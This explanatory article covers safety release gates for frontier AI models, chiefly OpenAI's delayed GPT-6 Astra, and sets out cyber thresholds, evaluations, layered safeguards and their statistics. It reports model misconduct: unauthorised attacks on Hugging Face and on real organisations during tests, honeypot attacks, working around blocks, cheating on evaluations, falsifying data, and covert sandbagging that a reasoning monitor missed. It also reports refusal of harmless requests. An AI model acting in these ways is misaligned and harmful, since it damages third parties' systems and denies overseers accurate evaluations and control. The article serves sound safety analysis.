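# Safeguards as a condition for releasing frontier AI models

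## What is a release gate, and when does a safeguard block a launch?

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-6 Astra, because the company's tests could not rule out that the model was able to break into well-protected computer systems on its own. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after saying in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards now "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

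A release gate is a decision point at which a developer must meet stated conditions before giving a model to users. The companies that build the most capable AI models write such gates into published safety policies. Most of the conditions concern safeguards. Safety safeguards stop a model from helping with harmful actions or taking them itself, while security safeguards protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and intrusion. Unlike ordinary product checks, which identify models that work badly, release gates apply to models that are good at something dangerous, so they are more likely to apply as a model improves.

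### Models, weights and ways to release them

The policies apply to "frontier" models. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define these as highly capable general-purpose models that handle a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Such a model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

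A developer can put a model to use in four ways, which differ mainly in who gets access and who holds the weights. The first is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. Before Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026, it spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal infrastructure, according to the model's system card (the document a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards). The second is release to vetted partners. Anthropic next gave Mythos Preview to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity only.

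General availability means any customer can use the model without individual vetting, usually through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or contracts for. A developer can release one model in two of these ways at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and offered vetted users the same model with looser safeguards as Claude Mythos 5.1.

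The fourth way is to publish the weights for download, which the developer can't undo. While the developer runs the model, it can close an account, fix a newly found jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) or withdraw the model. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't see their requests or delete their copies. They can also alter the model. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) points out that anyone with the weights may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's release gates, therefore treats a release of weights as a new deployment, which needs a fresh assessment if the old one no longer fits. Testers are supposed to match the access that attackers would have, for example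 by training the model further before judging what it can do.

### The gate as a conditional

Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or even development when they are not ready. With the terms spelled out, the gate reads:

> If a model has ability C, its developer may not deploy it in way D until safeguards S bring the residual risk below R.

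- *C* is a dangerous ability, which the policy describes in a written capability threshold. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches High if, among other things, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can build working exploits for zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. Devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal also counts as Critical.
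- *D* is the way of release. A model may pass for one D and fail for another. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that Astra's full cyber abilities would go at first only to a small group of testers, among them the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.
- *S* is the set of safeguards. For a cyber-capable model it might include training to refuse requests for exploits, classifiers (separate programs that score the model's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of misuse) and identity checks on customers.
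- *R* is the most residual risk that the developer will accept, where residual risk means what remains with the safeguards working. In the cyber case it is the chance that somebody still gets the model to produce, say, a working attack on a power grid.

R is the vaguest of the four. OpenAI defines a severe outcome as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it attaches no probability to that outcome. The risk must be "sufficiently" small, and people at the company decide what is sufficient.

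The evidence for C usually comes in gradually, although C looks firmer in principle. For this reason, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that developers must add protections once tests show a model getting close to the dangerous ability. The Astra hold worked in roughly this way. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra met the Critical threshold. It did not announce that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, so for more than three weeks it restricted work on the model because of an ability it had not yet confirmed.

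The conditional form also has a political advantage. If a model lacks the dangerous ability, its developer has to do little beyond testing. Karnofsky argues that people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them could therefore accept the same commitment. This depends on the tests, because the safeguard requirement never takes effect if they miss the ability.

### Misuse, unauthorised action and theft

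Residual risk adds up over three pathways to harm, and a safeguard that works well against one of them can be useless against another.

Misuse is the most familiar risk. For example, a criminal might use the model to break into a hospital's network. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer can make three kinds of argument that it has addressed this risk: the user cannot get the ability out of the model, monitoring will stop him before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or the people with access can be trusted not to try. In practice, developers combine these. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account reviews are meant to catch requests like the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

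In the second pathway, the model does something nobody authorised. This can happen without a malicious user, so vetting customers does not prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not learn of it until a week later. The relevant safeguards are training that keeps a model within its instructions, isolated test environments with little network access, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. OpenAI also built a test from the incident, giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioning that the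 absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

Preventing theft of the weights requires security safeguards, such as encrypting saved copies of the model, limiting which employees can access them, and watching for intruders. Safety safeguards do little once the weights are stolen, because the thief can remove the model's refusals and run it without monitoring. Theft has much the same effect as publishing the weights, except that only the thief has them at first. So a developer who claims to have contained misuse is also claiming that its weights are secure.

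The pathways can overlap. OpenAI's framework lists the company's own infrastructure among the systems that a Critical model might be able to hack, and a model that did so could disable monitoring or copy itself outside the company. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) classed both a model's theft and its escape during internal use as "containment risks", which come from merely possessing a powerful model, and distinguished them from the "deployment risks" of using one.

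Customers can misuse a model only once it launches, but the other two risks can arise earlier, so a gate at public release comes too late for them. Thieves can steal the weights as soon as they are worth stealing, and a model can take unauthorised actions as soon as it runs with access to tools, which may be during training. OpenAI's Critical threshold therefore restricts development as well as release.

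### Origin of the policies

Anthropic published the first of these voluntary policies on 19 September 2023. It modelled the policy's rising safety levels on the biosafety standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the next level. Anthropic credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, with developing the general framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also names METR as the first to introduce the idea. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which scored models from low to critical in four areas of risk. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai,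 had voluntarily agreed to publish frameworks of their own. The UK government stressed the most extreme of their promises, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

### Four kinds of hold

When a model is late, outsiders tend to hear that it is late "for safety". Four different things can lie behind that phrase.

A rule forbids release if certain conditions are met. Under the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, the company could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and could develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Staff still needed judgement to arrive at the score, but the score then determined whether the company could deploy the model or develop it further.

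A standard sets a goal and leaves someone to judge whether the developer has met it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework works this way at the High threshold, where safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Outsiders will find it much harder to show that a company has broken a standard than a rule. However, OpenAI had a decent reason for the change. Under the old rule, it determined a model's score after mitigation by rerunning its capability tests with safeguards on, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refused the test questions would score as harmless even if a simple jailbreak restored the ability. The 2025 version keeps something closer to a rule at the Critical threshold, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

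A discretionary hold is not required by any written policy, so the developer can lift it at any time without breaking a promise. Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic kept it from general release. A footnote in the model's system card states that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In April 2026, Anthropic amended the policy to clarify that it can pause development even when the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026).

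The last case is an ordinary delay, which happens because the model makes too many mistakes or the company lacks the computing power to serve it to customers. Safety work may well continue during the delay, and the announcement may mention it.

A missing safeguard blocked a launch if the model would have shipped on that date had the safeguard been ready. If the model still would not have shipped, the delay was an ordinary one. Blocked launches are of three kinds, which differ in what the policy required of the people who decided. A rule dictated the outcome, a standard required them to reach a judgement, and in a discretionary hold the policy required nothing.

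A release gate can change what a developer builds and sells without visibly stopping a launch. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should begin work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse protections from earlier ones. A developer that plans well may therefore never miss a launch date, so a record without delays is weak evidence that a gate has no effect.

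It can also be hard to tell whether inadequate safeguards are what limited a release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few partners to prioritise its use for cyber defence. Better classifiers would have lowered the risk of a general release but would not have given defenders a head start, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have released the model more widely even with excellent safeguards.

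Astra's delay had at least two causes. According to Forlini, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. The earlier pause stopped certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while OpenAI hardened its training systems. The later slowdown followed the finding of 7 August, and Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the Preparedness Framework required it. The same report called the timing of Astra's release unclear. Without a planned launch date to measure from, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay the release gate caused. OpenAI says only that it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks".

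## How do developers decide that a model's cyber abilities are dangerous?

A release gate applies only once a developer has decided that its model has, or may have, the dangerous ability. OpenAI's staff decide this by comparing test results with two written thresholds for cybersecurity. No test measures either threshold directly, so staff must ultimately judge whether a model has reached it. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the upper threshold.

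### The wording of High and Critical

A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's framework names two ways in which a model could do so:

- by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or
- by finding and exploiting, automatically, the kinds of flaws that matter in real operations.

Critical also has two clauses, and either is enough:

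- With tools, the model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It must manage this "without human intervention" and in "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Starting from only "a high level desired goal", the model can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets.

OpenAI's High threshold is mostly about the volume of attacks. A model could reach it by helping criminals run many more of the attacks they already run, and the threshold's second clause does not mention hardening. The Critical threshold is about attacks that defenders have not seen before. OpenAI considers these the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce", and it worries that one person acting alone could use them against military or industrial systems.

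The table of thresholds does not define any of its key terms, so their meaning has to be inferred from how testers apply them. In OpenAI's trials, a hardened target runs with the defences of its production version. When Astra broke into a browser build that lacked some of those defences, OpenAI's experts made it try again on the official release. It is unclear how much weaker a "reasonably hardened" target may be.

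"End-to-end" means that the model carries an attack from its starting point to its goal. In a narrower test, the model might only have to exploit a flaw that somebody else found. The starting point varies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks in which the attacker starts with some access.

The condition "without human intervention" rules out advice as well as hands-on help. In OpenAI's trials, people could set the goal and supervise for safety, but could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) restates the condition as "without a person guiding each step", which is looser because a model that needed a hint once a day would still meet it.

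### Why testers remove the safeguards

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals can hide an ability that a jailbreak would expose. It runs these tests at the highest settings and with the best available tools to approximate what a capable attacker could get from the model.

One of Astra's biology tests shows how much refusals can distort a score. Astra scored 63.33% on a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, below OpenAI's 80% warning level, but it had refused a large share of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper bound, the score rose to 90%.

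Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards included in released models. AISI has also given models internet access during such tests, because a human attacker would have it.

Testing a model's cyber abilities is itself risky. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

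### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. For each test, staff are supposed to choose in advance a score that would indicate that a model may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI then checks the test results through slower and more expensive work, such as trials led by human experts. The findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more research.

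The Astra system card gives the warning score for each biology test, but the text of its cyber section gives no warning scores. Readers can see that Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they can't tell what result would have reassured OpenAI.

ExploitBench, the best known of the cyber tests, is a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, but no working attack. An automatic grader looks for 16 signs of progress, the last of which is the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. The model makes five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt reaches the last sign, the model scores 100% for that flaw. Otherwise, it scores the percentage of the 16 signs that appeared in at least one attempt. The final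 score is the average over all 41 flaws.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. The scoring rule required only one success in five attempts on each flaw. The result is also little evidence of how Astra would do on zero-days, since all 41 flaws were already public. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of them in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to run its code.

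OpenAI built a private version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra ran attack code at much higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. Memory of old flaws can't explain that result. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks, so the test gave some evidence about unknown flaws, although OpenAI had designed it around known ones. OpenAI tested Astra with the access it gives to vetted defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary customers get a more restricted version.

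Two further tests cover other skills. SRE-Bench, a public benchmark, tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. It uses 262 files made from 19 privately written programs. Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, has 22 challenges on the kind of software OpenAI uses to contain untrusted code and filter network traffic. All but one of the flaws in these challenges are zero-days. The test is relevant to OpenAI's concern that a Critical model could attack the company's own infrastructure.

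The expert-led trials came next, and they are the closest of OpenAI's tests to the first Critical clause. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. After 29 hours Astra had a chain of exploits that worked against the build with missing defences, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release. The finished attack escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control. Both attacks relied on previously unknown flaws. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers and withheld the product names, so outsiders can't check how hard the targets were.

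OpenAI also hired an outside security company, Irregular, which tested Astra on three sets of challenges. The largest, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware. CyScenarioBench tests long attacks that require planning and recovering from mistakes.

| Test | What the figures count | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Challenges solved within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
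| Sandbox Bench | Targets exploited | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |

Astra's FrontierCyber successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

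That last finding fits poorly with the Critical rating, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had shown such success on one browser and one operating system. The two sets of results may differ because Irregular worked without public internet access or because the targets were different. Either way, OpenAI had to infer "many" from two strong examples and a lot of weaker ones. That inference seems reasonable only if the unnamed targets were as well defended as OpenAI says.

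### "Meets the threshold" and "cannot rule it out"

OpenAI's statements of 7 August and 1 September concern the same model and the same threshold, but they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Staff need positive evidence of the ability before they can say that a model meets the threshold, whereas they can say that they cannot rule it out if they simply lack convincing evidence against it. Inconclusive tests therefore require the developer to act under the second standard but not under the first.

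OpenAI acted on the second standard after only a few days of evaluations. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training. On a plain reading, "cannot rule out" is a lower bar than "appears likely", the framework's trigger for starting work on safeguards.

The lower bar makes sense because it is easier for tests to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One successful attack on a hardened browser proves that a model can do it, but a failed attempt might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that testers gave it too little time or poor tools. AISI has found that measured ability changes when models are allowed more computing power, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. If safeguards depended on a positive finding, a developer could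 avoid them by testing badly, but the "cannot rule it out" standard keeps them in place in that case.

The two possible errors also differ in cost. With a false alarm, the developer restricts a harmless model. It loses time and sales, and security teams wait longer for a useful tool. With a miss, a dangerous model goes out with safeguards that were designed for a weaker one. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting early has the lower expected cost when

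> *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss would do fifty times as much harm as a false alarm, precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 2%. Fifty is only an illustration, and OpenAI has not published a probability for Astra. The formula also ignores who is harmed. The developer bears much of *F*, but *M* falls largely on other people, so a company that considered only the harm to itself would wait too long to take precautions.

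A drawback is that the standard gets easier to meet as models improve. If developers can no longer rule out Critical abilities in any new model, they can't use that finding to identify which models need the most care, and they again need positive evidence that a model has those abilities.

### The Institute's hardest network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published its own evidence on the question. It tests models by having them attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's two Astra models broke through in every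 completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in all 12 runs, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

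Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that limit what can be concluded from these results. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show what a customer could do with the public version. No security team was watching the network, which matters because a typical attack lasts between 15 and 43 hours, and a real team would have had time to notice it. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start, so the runs are weaker evidence about the opening stage of an attack.

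AISI nevertheless said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are most useful for assessing the second clause of the Critical definition, which covers whole attacks against hardened targets, because the browser and operating-system trials barely tested this. The results for GPT-6 Astra came three months after its release, too late to inform the decision to release it.

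### Weaknesses of the tests

As models improve, they saturate benchmarks, scoring at or near the maximum, and a saturated benchmark can't separate a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI has retired both of the benchmarks it used to assess High cyber ability for this reason, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes ExploitBench as saturated too. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, another cyber benchmark. Saturation doesn't matter if the hardest questions lie above the threshold, but a perfect score on known flaws doesn't show how well a model would do on unknown ones. To address this, OpenAI uses newer flaws, private tests and longer expert trials. These take time to prepare, and one test, Zero Energy, was solved the first time AISI used it on the Astra models.

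Scores can also be too high when models cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some benchmarks now include checks for cheating. ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges that OpenAI also ran, gives credit only if a second AI system confirms that the model used the intended flaw.

As tests saturate, developers rely more on judgement. OpenAI's framework provides for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which is useful because anyone who relied on the ExploitBench score alone would have missed the contamination. But the people judging work for the company that wants to sell the model, and their evidence can be thin. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it held this view "with less confidence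 than for any prior model". The evidence included a survey of its own staff and examples of the model's shortcomings as a researcher. Anthropic promised to keep monitoring, whereas OpenAI had treated doubt about Astra's cyber abilities as a reason to act.

Another difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI has said that its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from tools can reveal a test. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its own platform, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

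A capability threshold may fail to flag a dangerous model if the model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check whether it would notice, OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

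Astra did this under instruction, and it did not hide what it was doing when the instructions mentioned the monitor without asking for evasion. Sandbagging also can't undermine the finding that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, because a model can't fake a working exploit. OpenAI's findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement are more vulnerable to sandbagging, because a model can hide an ability. Developers rely on findings like these to allow a release.

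The framework's remedy is either to test in a way that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability. The upper bound is easy to calculate for refusals, which testers can count, but much harder for wrong answers, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. Developers therefore also look for evidence outside the tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, where an ability missing from the test results might show up in ordinary work. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

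## How is it decided that the safeguards are good enough?

After OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it could release the model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff described the threats and the protections in an internal Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group used this report to make a recommendation, and the company's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary in the system card, without details that might help an attacker.

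The cyber threats OpenAI considered in that summary were a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, an attack on industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that would cost billions of dollars. For each, staff asked how much expertise, time, money or effort Astra would save the attacker. They also considered harmful actions that Astra might take without a malicious user. No single measure addresses all these risks, so developers combine several.

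### The layers

Developers first train a model to refuse harmful requests and, when it works as an agent with tools, to avoid harmful actions. OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts that look risky. At that setting, the model refuses most "dual-use" cyber requests, meaning those that could serve either attack or defence.

Classifiers check the answers that the model doesn't refuse to give. In OpenAI's system, a fast classifier scans every conversation for cybersecurity and biology content and sends any it finds to a slower reasoning model, which blocks answers that break the policy. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the internal activity of the model writing the answer. If the activity looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

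Account-level restrictions deal with behaviour that shows up only over time. If a user keeps trying to chain exploits together, OpenAI may monitor them more closely, apply the stricter refusal boundary, invite them to apply for trusted access, or ban them. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each of their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

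Another monitor looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself. It reads Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task if, for example, the model starts moving sensitive data without being asked. Because the monitor runs while the model works, a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. On some interfaces it can raise an alert but can't stop the task automatically.

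Developers also need a way to respond to new jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind probably has some "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned, so it tries to make them hard to find and quick to fix. One part of its automated search for Astra jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and it has a round-the-clock team for new reports.

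Finally, the developer has to protect the weights. Besides encryption and access controls, OpenAI limits what data can leave its networks, isolates its riskier research and runs a programme to detect threats from insiders.

### What Astra's results measured

OpenAI most prominently reported Astra's results on jailbreaks and on honeypots (planted targets that a model should leave alone). Results on two related tests were more mixed.

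| Test | What the figures count | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreaks | Disallowed requests refused | 59% | 91.5% |
| Honeypots | Runs with an attack on an off-limits target | 56% | 0% |
| Blocked commands | Runs with an attempt to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings | Runs in which the model worked around a barrier | 64% | 19% |

OpenAI ran all four tests without its production safeguards, so they measure only what training achieved. The complete system should stop more than 91.5% of those jailbreaks. The comparison with Sol needs care because attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly on them. As a control for Astra, OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's score runs from 88.4% to 94.4%, but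 this covers only chance variation on prompts like these, and criminals may use different ones.

For the honeypot test, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Astra never tried to get it, and solved the real task in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots built to match the test, although it did penalise cheating on other tasks during training. When OpenAI ran an updated version of the test in September, Sol attacked in 59.6% of runs, while Astra again never did.

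A safeguard can pass every test run and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 runs without a failure, a developer can therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below 1%.

Even a very large sample may not settle the matter. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate for that version of the task below about 0.015%. But at the highest reasoning effort, half of Apollo's samples from Astra included a stated suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo, which had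 only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Evaluators often work to short deadlines. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes one source as saying that outside evaluators get as little as five days with an unreleased model, down from about five weeks.

OpenAI also had people attack the safeguards as a whole. Four private companies tried to jailbreak Astra, with more feedback on what had blocked them than an ordinary user would get. They found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, which has to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model competent enough to carry it out. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Those searches were often done with access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard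 policies, which outsiders can't see. Finding these jailbreaks therefore seems to have taken unusual access, which is roughly what OpenAI is aiming for, but the results don't guarantee that the safeguards would stop an attacker more patient than the four companies.

### How much protection several layers give

The value of a second layer depends on whether it fails on the same attempts as the first. Here is an illustrative calculation. Attackers make 1,000 attempts, and trained refusal stops 91.5% of them, which leaves 85. A classifier then stops 95% of what remains. The 95% is an assumption, and so is the idea that the refusal rate from OpenAI's test would hold for real attackers. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to the model's, the share of attempts that succeed is

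> 0.085 × 0.05 = 0.00425,

or about 4 in 1,000. But if every attempt that beats the model also beats the classifier, all 85 succeed. The classifier might still have caught 95% of attacks in the developer's own tests, if few of those attacks were of the kind that beats the model.

In general, the chance that an attack succeeds is the chance that refusal fails multiplied by the chance that the classifier fails *given that refusal has failed*. A developer that tests each layer separately doesn't measure the second probability. It has to run the classifier on attempts that have already got past the model, or attack the whole system at once, as the four companies did. It can also try to make the layers fail on different attacks, which is why OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers for biology.

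Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At *q* = 0.085, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within eight attempts. At *q* = 0.00425, it takes about 163 attempts, and that many failures from one account ought to attract attention. Good layers therefore make account-level enforcement more effective, because they force attackers to make more attempts that can be detected.

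Enforcement is difficult because malicious users are rare. Suppose, as another illustration, that 100 out of 10 million sessions are malicious. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% would flag about 10,000 legitimate sessions. Even if it also caught 95 of the malicious ones, more than 99% of the sessions it flagged would be legitimate. A developer that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 105 honest users for each attacker.

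If a second, slower check clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps all the true ones, about 100 innocent sessions would remain beside the 95 malicious ones, few enough for people to review by hand. OpenAI's two-stage system takes this approach, but it can't remove the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, almost five times Sol's rate of 1%.

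### Can "sufficiently minimize" fail?

None of these figures is a measure of residual risk. A simple estimate of the number of severe incidents would be

> *N* × *q* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of malicious attempts, *q* is the share that get past the safeguards, and *h* is the chance that a successful attempt leads to severe harm. Jailbreak tests give some idea of *q*. Nobody has a good estimate of *N* or *h* for a model with abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI's leaders therefore had to combine test results with a view about who the attackers are and what else they would need, such as money or a way into the target's network.

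A standard like this is arguably too vague for a model to fail. The system card contains plenty of bad news, including a substantial drop in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning, and the leaders still found the safeguards sufficient. They may have been right, but an outsider can't name a test result that would have changed their decision. OpenAI promises not to accept further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not give the limit, and the full Safeguards Report is confidential.

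The usual argument against fixed pass marks is that developers would game them or that they would soon be out of date. OpenAI's results illustrate both problems. If a policy required models to refuse 90% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, a developer could meet it with a model that refuses nearly everything. OpenAI suspects that some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests as well. Test prompts also become outdated. Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in the set that OpenAI used for Astra, because newer attackers had learned to beat models of its generation, and a pass mark based on older prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

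The risk that a threshold will be gamed or become outdated is a reason not to set a single permanent one, but a developer could still set thresholds for each launch. It could write down before testing which results would stop the launch, have an outside group keep the test questions secret, and choose new questions for the next model. OpenAI already sets warning scores for many of its capability tests, which are just as likely to be gamed or become outdated.

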